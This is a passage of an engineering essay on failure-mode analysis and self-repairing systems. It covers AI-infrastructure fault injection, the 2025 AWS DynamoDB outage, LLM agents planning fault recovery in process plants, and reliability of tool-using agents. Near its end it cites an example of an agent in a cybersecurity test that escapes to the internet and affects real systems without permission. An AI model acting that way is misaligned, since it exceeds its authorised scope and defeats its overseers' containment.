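If the repair takes place 40 time units after detection, the wrong value has reached only the evaluating component, and the repair removes both. If the repair takes place after 90 units, the value has already reached the controller, which the repair leaves in place. The new GPS measurement is correct, but the old error is still in the system and can cause a collision. The repair is the same in both cases, so an analysis that ignored time would rate them equally.

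Vehicles in the convoys also meet and connect in arrangements that nobody analyzed in advance. Priesterjahn proposes running the analysis while the system operates, and blocking any reconfiguration that would make a hazard more likely than the safety requirements allow. The analysis software then becomes part of the recovery system and adds its own failure modes.

The objection is right about the standard table, but FMEA is still useful. Güdemann and colleagues themselves suggest using an FMEA for first guesses at the critical sets, since the number of possible sets doubles with every added failure mode. A team could also extend the table to record, for each failure, whether reconfiguration can restore the service, which further failures would prevent that, and how soon the reconfiguration must finish. The extended table would not cover every combination, but the team could use it to see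 where it needs a formal analysis.

### Mapping failures by causing them

All these methods need a correct list of dependencies, and large systems change too often for people to keep one up to date by hand. Arshad and colleagues acknowledge that a system can contain dependencies missing from any specification.

Fault injection can reveal how failures spread between components. *Automatic Failure-Path Inference* (Candea et al., 2003) describes a technique that maps these paths in internet applications without prior knowledge of how the applications work. It first injects faults into the components and records which others fail as a result, which takes a matter of hours. Once the application is in use, the technique relies only on observation and updates the map when a new failure spreads in an unexpected way.

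If the map of how failures spread shows that a failure in one component reaches only one other, recovery software can restart those two and leave the rest running. A missing link in the map would make the restart too small, so the software should check the result and restart a larger group if the problem remains.

The choice of faults matters too. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories on failures in AI systems and found that developers of fault injection tools pay too little attention to analyses of real failures. In *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from repair records instead. They studied three generations of AI training computers at an unnamed operator of very large data centers. Three of the four researchers work at Meta.

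They divide the self-healing system into four layers:

- *Hardware,* such as processors, power supplies and cables.
- *Firmware,* the built-in software that monitors the hardware.
- *Management software,* which collects the signals and diagnoses faults.
- *Orchestration,* which takes machines out of service, arranges repairs and returns them to work.

The oldest platform, Alpha, had produced 72,550 repair tickets in four years, and 49% of them involved more than one layer. Tickets that involved all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for tickets that involved only one.

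The researchers turned these records into a graph, linking two subsystems if at least 50 tickets named both, and estimated the probability that a fault in one would appear in the other. They acknowledge that two subsystems can appear on the same ticket by coincidence, so a link does not prove that one failure caused the other. The reported counts also need explaining, because one link is based on 80,493 tickets, more than the whole collection. For the newer platforms, Beta and Gamma, they drew the links from design documents and test plans.

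They then compared the graphs with the operator's existing tests and found that hundreds of tests exercised at most a quarter of the links. None of those tests examined firmware behavior, orchestration or failures that crossed several layers.

Their own method picks one fault at a time. It scores each possible test by how often similar faults have occurred (weight 0.4), how much of the system the fault could reach (0.3), and how many untested links it would exercise (0.3). After each test, it updates the scores. If a fault spreads along an unknown path, the method adds the path to the graph and creates more tests around it.

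| Platform | Existing tests | Links they exercise | Tests needed for all links, chosen by score | Tests needed for all links, chosen at random (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | 233 | 7 of 34 | 10 | Not reported |
| Beta | 459 | 7 of 29 | 12 | 14 |
| Gamma | 384 | 5 of 20 | 9 | 11 |

Choosing tests at random worked almost as well as choosing them by score, so most of the gain came from designing tests that cross layers. Each of these tests takes more time and people than a simple check, although the researchers estimate that the total effort is far lower. The results in the table come from simulations. They show that a short list of tests could reach every link in the graph, but not that the self-healing system would pass those tests. The graph may also be missing failures that have never occurred.

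Kulkarni and colleagues also carried out four of the nine tests on real Gamma hardware:

- *Network card:* they caused transmission errors at a rate too low for the firmware to log. The management software still noticed, because it tracked the error count itself.
- *Circuit board:* they simulated a power fault that made some sensors disappear. Nothing raised an alarm, because the health checker examined only sensors that returned a reading.
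- *Cooling:* they sent signals for a coolant leak and an overheating processor at the same time. The software issued two separate urgent repair recommendations, although a leak can cause overheating.
- *Temperature alarm:* they altered a threshold so that the firmware reported a critical temperature when the real one was far lower. The management software accepted the report without checking it.

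In all four tests, the fault or its signal spread along the links in the graph. But the graph did not predict the most useful findings, such as the health checker's failure to detect missing sensors. An engineer could enter each of these findings in an FMEA as a new failure mode with a specific remedy, such as an alarm for any sensor that stops reporting. The temperature test also shows why assuming there are no false alarms is risky, since one wrong firmware setting could start a repair on a healthy machine.

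## Amazon's DynamoDB outage of October 2025: automation that could not repair itself

Arshad's planner and the Augsburg factory cell ran in simulations or on a few machines. On October 19, 2025, a much larger self-repairing system failed in everyday use at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, emptied the record for the main address in the Northern Virginia region and could not restore it. Two more automated systems failed during the recovery, and the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

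Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so the effects spread widely. CRN's *Amazon's Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And 'Apology'* cites a preliminary estimate of up to $581 million in insured losses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a timing bug between two copies of the same program. Some early speculation had blamed a rogue AI, according to The Friday Deploy's *Demystifying the postmortem from Monday's AWS outage*. Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, later explained the timing bug in more detail in a conference talk. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a machine-generated transcript of the talk.

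### The loop that manages the addresses

Before a customer's software can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. In each region, the name leads to one of hundreds of load balancers. AWS constantly adds capacity and moves traffic, so it uses two kinds of program to keep the directory up to date:

- *Planner:* it monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and regularly writes a plan, which lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should receive.
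- *Enactors:* three identical programs pick up the latest plan and apply it in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. They run independently in three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers, so that one can continue if another breaks down.

In MAPE-K terms, the Planner monitors, analyzes and plans, and the Enactors execute. If the Planner fails, no new plans appear and the addresses stay as they are, which is usually harmless for a while. The Enactors have few dependencies because AWS expected to need them in emergencies.

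DynamoDB has several addresses in each region, and an Enactor works through them one at a time. Before changing an address, it must get a lock, a temporary record naming the only Enactor allowed to make changes. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. According to Howard, other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team put theirs in Route 53 so that the repair system would not depend on the service it might have to repair.

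Each plan becomes a complete new set of DNS records, and the address points to whichever set is in use. Enactors can therefore switch plans by changing one pointer. They also delete very old sets so that the records don't pile up.

### The race, step by step

A race condition is a bug whose effect depends on the order in which simultaneous actions finish. The plan numbers below are illustrative.

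1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use. It is, so A starts work.
2. A fails to obtain a lock several times in a row and waits after each attempt. Normally all three Enactors lose about equally often.
3. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B picks up plan 145 and quickly applies it to every address.
4. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
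5. A finally obtains the lock for the main address and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It does not repeat the check from step 1.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is 35 generations old. The main address now leads nowhere.

The lock worked throughout, allowing only one Enactor to change an address at a time, but it did not ensure that the Enactor's plan was recent. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (muratbuffalo, 2025) describes the bug as a classic flaw in which a program checks a condition and acts on it later, when it may no longer hold. Running three Enactors protects against the loss of a machine, but it also made it possible for one Enactor to overwrite another's newer plan.

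The next plan should have corrected the empty address quickly. But whenever an Enactor changes the main address, it must also update a rollback record, which lets operators return to the previous plan. Plan 110 no longer existed, so the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle this, and the whole update failed. Every Enactor failed in the same way on every later plan, so the rollback step prevented the system from repairing itself.

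In the dependability taxonomy, the race was an elusive fault and the rollback bug was a solid fault. Retrying did not help even after the race was over, because the race had left an error in the stored records that activated the rollback bug on every attempt.

### Restoring the address

During the outage, Route 53 reported each lookup as successful but returned no addresses. The failed connections were still obvious, and the team responsible received hundreds of alarms. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but Howard said it "got lost in the noise", and the engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the source. An FMEA would probably have given the failure a good detection rating because of that alarm.

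The response was slow for a similar reason. Many of the repair tools needed a working Enactor, so the engineers had to fix some of the tools first. The DNS records also had long machine-generated names, which tired people found hard to tell apart. The engineers restored the records at 2:25 AM, but some customers' systems had cached the empty answer and did not repeat the lookup until as late as 2:40.

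AWS gives these times, in Pacific Daylight Time:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 PM, October 19 | DynamoDB's main address becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM, October 20 | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair important tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the address; the server-lease manager begins to recover, then collapses |
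| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the lease manager's machines |
| 5:28 AM | All leases are active again, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers begin to have more connection errors |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects the failing health checks |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
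| 1:50 PM | The server rental service works normally |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |
| 2:20 PM | The main event ends |

DynamoDB's address was missing for 157 minutes, less than a fifth of the total disruption. Most of it came from failures during recovery. The data warehouse service Redshift was not fully restored until 4:05 AM on October 21, because its repair software kept trying to replace machines when no replacements were available.

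### Server leases: overload after the database returned

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software keeps a lease on each physical server and renews the lease every few minutes through a check that uses DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

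When DynamoDB returned, the lease manager tried to restore leases across the whole region. There were so many that requests timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. A simplified example shows why the queue did not clear by itself:

waiting time = requests in the queue ÷ requests processed per minute

Suppose the manager processes 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. A queue of 300 clears in three minutes, before any request expires. With a queue of 1,200, the first 500 succeed and the other 700 expire, and their retries join the queue behind them. If the manager does not discard expired requests, it spends the next seven minutes on them, and by then the retries have expired too. The manager stays busy but restores no more leases, even though the database is working again.

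AWS calls this state congestive collapse and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several measures before one worked. Restarting the manager's machines emptied the queues, and limiting new requests kept them short. All the leases were back 74 minutes later.

AWS had seen this kind of failure before. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an outage in September 2015 that began with a brief network problem. DynamoDB's storage servers have to confirm regularly with a central service which data they hold. Many servers tried to do this at once, which slowed the central service, and they kept retrying. Servers unaffected by the network problem then failed to get confirmation too, and the error rate settled at about 55%. Engineers could not add capacity at first because the central service was too busy to process their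 commands. They had to pause the servers' requests before they could repair it.

All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023), an Amazon engineering article, also warns that clients retry when a system slows down, which makes it slower still. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small application wrote to DynamoDB with AWS's default retry settings, and the database took nearly 20 minutes to stabilize after a retry storm. Overload after an outage was therefore a known failure mode that an analyst could have copied from an earlier table.

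### Health checks: removing capacity that worked

Restoring the leases led to a large backlog in the system that distributes network settings, which a new virtual server needs before it can communicate. Load balancers began to use new servers before their settings had fully arrived. Health checks on these servers alternately failed and passed, although the servers and load balancers themselves were healthy. The automation removed the capacity from DNS after each failure and restored it after the next success.

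The constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, in which Route 53 stops sending customer traffic to an entire availability zone, as AWS explains in its guidance on load balancers. Failover is a sensible response to a broken zone, but it is dangerous when the checks are wrong. Suppose an application has equal capacity in three zones, each at 50% load. Removing one zone raises the load on the other two to 75%, and removing a second would leave the last zone at 150% of its capacity.

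The errors also had effects that were hard to reverse. The failed health checks caused automation to shut down internal servers used by Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs on demand. Lambda could not quickly replace them because EC2 was still having trouble starting new servers.

At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. For the next four and a half hours, the load balancers would not have failed over automatically if a zone had actually failed.

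A limit on how fast the automation could remove capacity would have reduced the harm without switching the automation off. AWS had already added such a limit to another tool after an outage of its S3 storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an engineer mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended. AWS then made the tool remove servers more slowly and never take a system below its minimum capacity, and promised to check its other operational tools for similar safeguards. Like the S3 tool before that change, the failover automation in 2025 had no adequate limit on the damage a wrong input could do.

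### Classifying the three failures

All the underlying faults appear to be software development faults, which the taxonomy classifies as permanent, but the errors they produced lasted for different lengths of time.

| | DNS plans | Server leases | Health checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Enactors check a plan's age only once; clean-up can delete the plan in use; updates fail if that plan is missing | The manager accepts more requests and retries than it can finish in time | Servers enter service before their network settings arrive; failover can remove too much capacity |
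| Trigger | One Enactor repeatedly fails to obtain a lock | Leases across the region need restoring together | A backlog delays network settings |
| Error | The main address points to a deleted plan | The queue fills with requests that will expire | The system marks healthy servers as unhealthy |
| Failure | DNS supplies no address for DynamoDB | AWS cannot start new virtual servers | Connections fail because too little capacity remains |
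| Persistence of the error | Until a person repairs the records | Until engineers clear the queue, even though the database has returned | Intermittent while network settings are late |

Each failure was an external fault for the next system. Under the taxonomy, the lease manager's poor handling of long queues would be a vulnerability, because it let the database outage keep causing harm after the outage had ended. Restarting the lease manager helped because the error was in its queue, but restarting an Enactor would have left the damaged DNS records unchanged.

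### Three rows for the table

AWS has not published an FMEA of these systems. The rows below are a reconstruction in hindsight, and only the last column comes from AWS.

| Part | Failure mode and cause | Effects | Detection | Response | Change AWS announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enactor | Installs a very old plan because its freshness check is out of date | Clean-up deletes the plan; customers cannot reach DynamoDB; no Enactor can install another plan | Compare the plan with the one in use at the moment of the change; raise a priority alarm for an empty address | Reject the old plan; never delete a plan in use; keep a repair tool that works without an Enactor | Fix the race; add protection against wrong plans |
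| Lease manager | Cannot finish requests before they expire, because too many leases need restoring | No new virtual servers, even after the database returns | Compare the waiting time with the time limit for a request | Limit new requests, discard expired ones, and restart by a written procedure | Test the recovery workflow |
| Health checks | Mark healthy servers as failed because their network settings are late | Failover removes working capacity; the remaining servers may be overloaded | Look for many simultaneous failures, or servers that alternate between passing and failing | Wait for the settings; limit removals; call an engineer when the limit is reached | Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove; slow incoming work when queues grow |

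The queue-based limit in the last row applies to EC2's "data propagation systems", apparently the software that distributes network settings. It would address the cause of the false health checks, while the limit on removals would contain their effect. For the lease manager, AWS announced only the additional tests. These may reveal a future collapse before customers experience it, but they would not shorten a queue, and the summary mentions no change to the manager's retries.

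### Could an analysis have found the race?

There is a good case that a software FMEA could have identified this failure, since stale data and actions in the wrong order are standard entries, and "an Enactor installs an old plan" combines the two. The designers had clearly considered the possibility, because they wrote a freshness check. They also knew that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, but judged this harmless because another Enactor would soon correct it. Howard said that the plan in this case was "much older than we ever imagined".

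An analyst could have asked two more ordinary questions: what if the clean-up deletes a plan that is in use, and what if the rollback record has nothing to point to? Clean-up software caused similar trouble at the internet company Cloudflare in February 2026, when a job meant to remove unused address blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers stopped it, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.

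The exact sequence, however, required a slow Enactor, a fast one, and a clean-up at just the wrong moment, none of which is a failure in itself. An analyst using an FMEA to trace one failure at a time would have no reason to combine them. Ordinary tests were unlikely to find the sequence either. Howard said that a test of this code might run a million times without producing it.

A model checker, which tries all possible runs of a model as in the Augsburg study, is better suited to the task. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled one Planner and two Enactors under the rule that the active plan must never be deleted. The checker found a sequence that broke this rule, in which a fast Enactor applies plan 4, a slow one then installs plan 3, and the fast one deletes plan 3. The race disappeared when Younas made the critical steps indivisible,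 so that no other Enactor could act between them.

Younas acknowledges having had the benefit of hindsight, and the model's level of detail also mattered. In the first version of the model on muratbuffalo, each Enactor did all its work in a single step, so the race could not occur. It appeared only after the work was split into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. An analyst who assumed that an Enactor always finished without interruption would have missed the bug even with a model checker. Felipe (2025) argued in the mailing-list discussion *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* that nobody needed a formal tool to see the problem, and that separate checks and updates of DNS records had worked for so long that no one considered them a risk.

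Before the outage, AWS had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but not of this system. The team built one afterward and found that the original design was correct but the code had gradually departed from it. A model of the design alone would therefore not have revealed the race, and an FMEA based on the design documents might not have revealed it either.

An FMEA would most plausibly have helped by leading to a simple safeguard, such as a rule against deleting the plan in use. This rule protects the address without requiring the analyst to predict the events that lead to an attempted deletion. A repair tool that worked without an Enactor would also have shortened the outage, whatever had emptied the address.

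AWS's support site shows how an incomplete list of failure modes can defeat a safeguard. During the outage, the site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had enabled it to bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond, but they had not planned for invalid data. The system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

### What AWS has changed since

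AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide after the outage because the same race could have occurred in any region. The addresses did not change while the team worked on the code. According to Howard, the team had written and validated a fix for the race by October 22, deployed it to the first region by October 24, and had the automation running again everywhere by October 28.

The team used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to search large log files from three systems. It pointed to a failure at 11:49:33 PM, which turned out to be an effect of the deletion about a minute earlier but still helped the engineers narrow their search. They also used the assistant to write the formal model and compare it with the code. Some of the differences it found were only simplifications in the model, but others explained the race. After the fix, the team repeated the comparison and found the problem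 gone. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a proof that the code matches the model, because the assistant could have missed a difference.

The DynamoDB team is also dividing the service into cells, isolated copies that each serve some customers and have their own address and DNS management. A similar failure would then affect one cell instead of a region. Howard also discussed sending routine changes through a slower channel. Most new plans came from capacity and traffic changes that were not urgent, and with fewer plans the delayed Enactor would not have fallen so far behind. But a separate emergency channel would rarely be used, so engineers would have less reason to trust it. The team had not decided what to do.

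Howard gave no update on the changes to the lease manager and load balancers. As of July 2026, AWS had added no newer outage to its list of post-event summaries, and drone strikes and a cooling failure triggered the AWS outages in Haranas's review of 2026. A year without a repeat is only weak evidence that the fixes work, because the race was rare even before them.

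## Process plants: a language model that proposes recovery plans

AWS's engineers had to finish the DynamoDB recovery by hand because the automation could not repair itself. In chemical plants, people normally handle faults this way. When a pipe clogs or a sensor drifts, operators read the alarms, work out the cause and decide what to do. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas et al., 2025) points out that one symptom can have several causes, each needing a different response, and that written instructions rarely cover this.

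*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could take over part of the job by proposing recovery plans. Ordinary software checks each plan before any plant equipment moves. All the tests were in simulation.

### Fault-tolerant control

A feedback loop can hide a fault for a while. If deposits build up on a reactor's cooling surface, the controller opens the cooling valve wider and the temperature stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't increase cooling any further, and the temperature starts to rise.

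Fault-tolerant control aims to keep a plant meeting its goals after a fault, perhaps with worse performance. *What is Fault-Tolerant Control?* (Blanke, Frei and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two methods. Accommodation changes the controller but keeps its connections to the plant, while reconfiguration changes those connections, for example by switching to a spare pump. If neither works, a supervisor has to choose a more modest goal, such as lower output or a safe shutdown.

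Blanke and colleagues start the design with an FMEA of each component and combine the results to trace how faults spread. They then work back from the severe effects to the faults the system must detect. They note that a traditional FMEA covers how faults spread but not how to handle them. Like the Parker Solar Probe team, they don't require a full diagnosis, only that engineers locate a fault precisely enough to stop its effects.

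### States and guard conditions

The planning in *From Detection to Action* uses a state machine, which lists the states a plant can be in and the allowed transitions between them. A guard condition is a test that must pass before a transition can happen. The invented example below is a tank with an inlet valve, a main outlet valve and a bypass valve.

| From | To | Guard condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
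| Filling | Full | The level has reached 90% |
| Full | Emptying through the main valve | The inlet is closed and the main valve is open |
| Fault | Isolated | The inlet is closed |
| Isolated | Emptying through the bypass | The bypass valve is open |

Suppose the main valve sticks shut when the tank is full. A valid recovery path goes from "fault" to "isolated" to "emptying through the bypass", with commands to close the inlet and then open the bypass valve. A plan that goes directly from "fault" to "emptying through the bypass" fails the check because the list does not include that transition.

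A valid path can still be unsafe. If the tank holds 500 liters and the vessel below it has room for only 200, the plan satisfies every guard but still causes a spill. To catch this, the software must simulate the liquid as well as check the list.

### From a detected fault to a checked plan

The recovery system works in six steps:

1. *Detection:* conventional software compares the measurements with normal operation and reports the type of fault.
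2. *Planning:* the language model receives the fault and the relevant part of the state machine, and proposes a path to an operating state.
3. *Action:* a second call to the model turns the path into commands, such as which pumps to run or what temperature to aim for.
4. *Simulation:* a digital twin, a software model of the plant, carries out the commands with the fault present.
5. *Validation:* fixed rules check the result against safety limits, recovery time and what the equipment can do.
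6. *Feedback:* if the plan fails, the reason goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. After a set number of attempts or a time limit, a conventional safety system takes over.

Arshad's planner for distributed software also computed repairs when they were needed, but it searched a formal list of actions. A language model can also use descriptions in ordinary language.

### What the tests found

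The first test system copies a laboratory mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The model decides which route the liquid takes and which equipment to switch on. The second is a stirred reactor in which conventional controllers hold the temperature, level and inlet flow. Here the model changes only the controllers' targets, called setpoints.

Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, which they chose for speed and cost. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

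| System | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixing unit | Main pump fails | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Main pump weakens | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit | Main line clogs | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Deposits reduce cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Outlet pump weakens | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve sticks nearly closed | 10 | 4 |
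| Total | | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |

The published totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, apparently because they include ten runs without a fault. The reactor test counts a run as a failure if the pre-programmed fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept running.

GPT-4o-mini made two kinds of mistake in the mixing unit. With a weakened pump, the planning step chose the right plan, but the action step also switched on the main pump it was supposed to avoid. With a faulty sensor, the planning step chose the bypass although the main route still worked, and the action step carried out that wrong plan correctly. Feedback corrected every run that needed it after a pump failure, clog or leak, but only 44% of those with a weakened pump and 33% of those with a faulty sensor. Telling the model that its plan had failed was often not enough when it had misinterpreted the fault.

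The results depended heavily on the checks. The reported rates imply that GPT-4o-mini needed at least one correction in about 45 of its 60 runs. GPT-4.1-mini needed none in its ten runs on the mixing unit, but so few runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%.

An average run took 33 to 41 seconds in the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds in the reactor, depending on the model. A single call to the model took two to four seconds. The rest of the time went to data retrieval from the plant, simulation, checks and repeated attempts.

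### What an FMEA could add

The model draws on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the plant. The graph's sources include piping diagrams, operating limits, state machines, control loops, and tables showing which conditions shut down which equipment. The graph also links symptoms to faults. Vyas and colleagues do not list an FMEA among its sources. Gill and colleagues mention a separate project that used language models to improve FMEA tables, but they describe it as static analysis that does not extend to operation.

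An FMEA could supply the distinctions that GPT-4o-mini missed. In the illustrative rows below, the responses are based on the two test systems, and the evidence column shows the kind of entry an engineer might add.

| Failure mode | Evidence that separates it from similar faults | Response | Response to forbid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main pump weakens | Flow is too low for the pump's speed, with no pressure build-up | Use the bypass pump | Running the main pump as well |
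| Level sensor sticks | The reading stays constant while liquid flows in or out | Stay on the main route and estimate the level from the flows | Switching to the bypass |
| Cooling valve sticks nearly closed | Coolant flow stays low when the controller asks for more | Reduce the inlet flow so that the reaction produces less heat | Asking for more cooling |

The last column would be especially useful, because the validation software could enforce it as a rule before running any simulation. That rule would have blocked both of GPT-4o-mini's typical mistakes in the mixing unit. An FMEA could also list the faults that the simulator must be able to reproduce, and give the time to harm for each fault, which limits how long planning can take.

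### How the recovery system can fail

*From Detection to Action* optimistically assumes that the detector has already identified the fault correctly. In a follow-up, *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a larger plant, a reactor connected to a distillation column, in 20 fault scenarios. A rule-based diagnosis program ranked a true fault first in 14 of them, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. Most of the mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms.

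A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than a bad plan because it can also make the simulator's check unreliable. In *From Detection to Action*, the planner and the simulator receive the same fault type, so a wrong diagnosis can make both fail, which is a common-cause failure. If the detector reports a weak pump when the real problem is a leak, the model plans for a weak pump and the simulator confirms that the plan works for a weak pump. The best remaining evidence is the plant's response, so software should compare real and predicted measurements after each action and stop if they diverge. The design makes this harder because, after an approved action, the monitor ignores expected deviations unless they cross a hard safety limit.

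A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a good action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes judging the two separately, and accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper answers when the evidence is weak. In an example from *OperAItor*, a drum that collects liquid from the distillation column was leaking, and an agent whose plans nobody checked lowered the drum's target level. The command was within the permitted range, but it made the controller draw off more liquid. The plant shut down about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes with no agent. With simulation, the system reduced production instead, and the drum held out until the leak ended.

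A second language model is a less dependable check than simulation. When GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, the plant stopped in 9 of 20 scenarios if nothing checked whether its plans were wise, in 11 if another call to the same model judged them, and in 5 if a simulation tested them. Under a different procedure with fewer decisions, the figures were 7, 6 and 7. Each scenario ran only once per setup, so small differences mean little.

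The simulation results in *OperAItor* also depend on an unrealistically accurate simulator, a perfect copy of the plant that includes the true fault. A real simulator can share a wrong assumption with the language model. In an earlier experiment with two small heaters, described in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model's prediction of a temperature 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high. The model had ignored heat loss in some of its calculations. Plans based on that prediction would have passed a simulator with the same omission. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the simulator against plant records and requiring plans to work over a range of conditions.

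The model also has limited time to decide. On the real heaters, it took an average of 34 seconds, compared with 12 seconds in simulation. The heaters' state kept changing while the model worked, so the new readings no longer matched its predictions and it needed more attempts. *OperAItor* avoids the problem by stopping the plant's clock during each decision.

The published figures show what could happen with the clock running. After one of the column's pumps fails, the plant shuts down in 6.9 minutes, or 414 seconds. Detection took about 120 seconds in a separate test. With simulation, an average decision took 118 seconds for GPT-5 nano but 405 seconds for Mistral 7B, a small model running on a local computer:

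- *GPT-5 nano:* 120 + 118 = 238 seconds, which leaves almost three minutes
- *Mistral 7B:* 120 + 405 = 525 seconds, almost two minutes too late

A plan should therefore carry an expiry time, and the software should check the plant's current state again just before acting.

The rule for what happens when attempts run out needs its own row in the FMEA. Gill and colleagues describe a safety system that takes over when no plan passes, but in the published algorithm for their test, the software sends the last rejected action to the plant. The 2026 design hands control to a fallback instead. *OperAItor* adds 11 interlocks, automatic protections that the agent cannot switch off. These limit the damage from a bad plan, although an interlock cannot open a stuck valve.

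### Would a fixed table do as well?

A table with five rows, one for each fault, would probably be enough for the mixing unit. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that four of the unit's five faults require the bypass, while a sensor fault leaves the main route usable. The table would respond almost instantly and give the same answer every time, and engineers could test every row in advance. The tutorial advises against a language model when rules already capture the problem, when the range of faults is narrow, or when the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

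An FMEA can produce such a table directly. *Development of an automated technique for failure modes and effects analysis* (1999) set out to give designers decision tables showing where to stop a fault from spreading.

None of these experiments compares the language model with a good table. In *OperAItor*, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios without an agent, and in 5 to 8 with the more capable models, some form of checking and the procedure with fewer decisions. But four of the 20 scenarios are single pump failures with a spare available, and one rule, "start the spare", would address all four. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o always found a valid path through the state machine within five corrections, but a standard search program would find the shortest path without corrections.

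Tables become less practical when faults combine or when the response must be adjusted to current conditions. Ten faults form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the right inlet flow for a poorly cooled reactor depends on its temperature at that moment. A language model can take such details into account and explain its choice to an operator. Engineers can also add new equipment to the knowledge graph without rewriting every response.

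The advantage is smaller for faults that nobody has foreseen. A model can propose a plan for one, but Vyas and colleagues acknowledge in *From Detection to Action* that the simulator can test plans only against faults that engineers have already modeled. Some known faults also have no good recovery action. In four *OperAItor* scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions tested kept the plant within its limits, so the right response was to call for help or begin a controlled shutdown.

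A plant can combine the two approaches by using the table whenever a row clearly matches, and the model only when none does or when someone has to choose new setpoints. If the checks fail or time runs out, the plant would go to a safe state. Engineers could review the model's successful plans afterward and add the reliable ones to the table, so that the plant would not need the model the next time the same fault occurred.

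## Tool-using language-model agents: matching the recovery to the failure

In the plant experiments, ordinary software checked the language model's plan before any equipment moved. Many language-model agents act without such a check. They call tools, which are programs that query databases, edit files and send messages. Any tool can fail, and the agent then has to decide whether to try again, do something else or stop.

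### The agent's loop

Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a language model running in a loop. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it access to tools and memory. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent for last month's total revenue:

1. The model reads the request and chooses an action, here a query to the sales database.
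2. The harness runs the query.
3. The result returns to the model as text.
4. The model either chooses another action or gives its answer.

The model is the controller in this loop, and the tools are its sensors and actuators. A wrong query result is therefore a sensor fault, like a stuck thermometer. The model also usually determines when the task is finished, so a wrong result can go straight into the answer.

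### An FMEA for AI systems

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to such systems under the name AI-FMEA. They sort failures into four levels:

- *Component:* the model, its data or a tool fails, for example through a wrong prediction or a timeout.
- *Operational loop:* the agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check, relies on outdated memory or retries without end, even if each output looks plausible.
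- *Agent conduct:* the agent's actions go beyond what it may do, or violate requirements such as privacy and honesty.
- *Network and governance:* several agents lose information or reinforce one another's mistakes, or the people in charge supervise them poorly.

One incident can involve every level. In their example, an agent in a cybersecurity test finds a way out to the internet (component), continues past the limits of the test (loop), and affects real systems without permission (conduct). The incident also shows that the testers' oversight was weak (governance).

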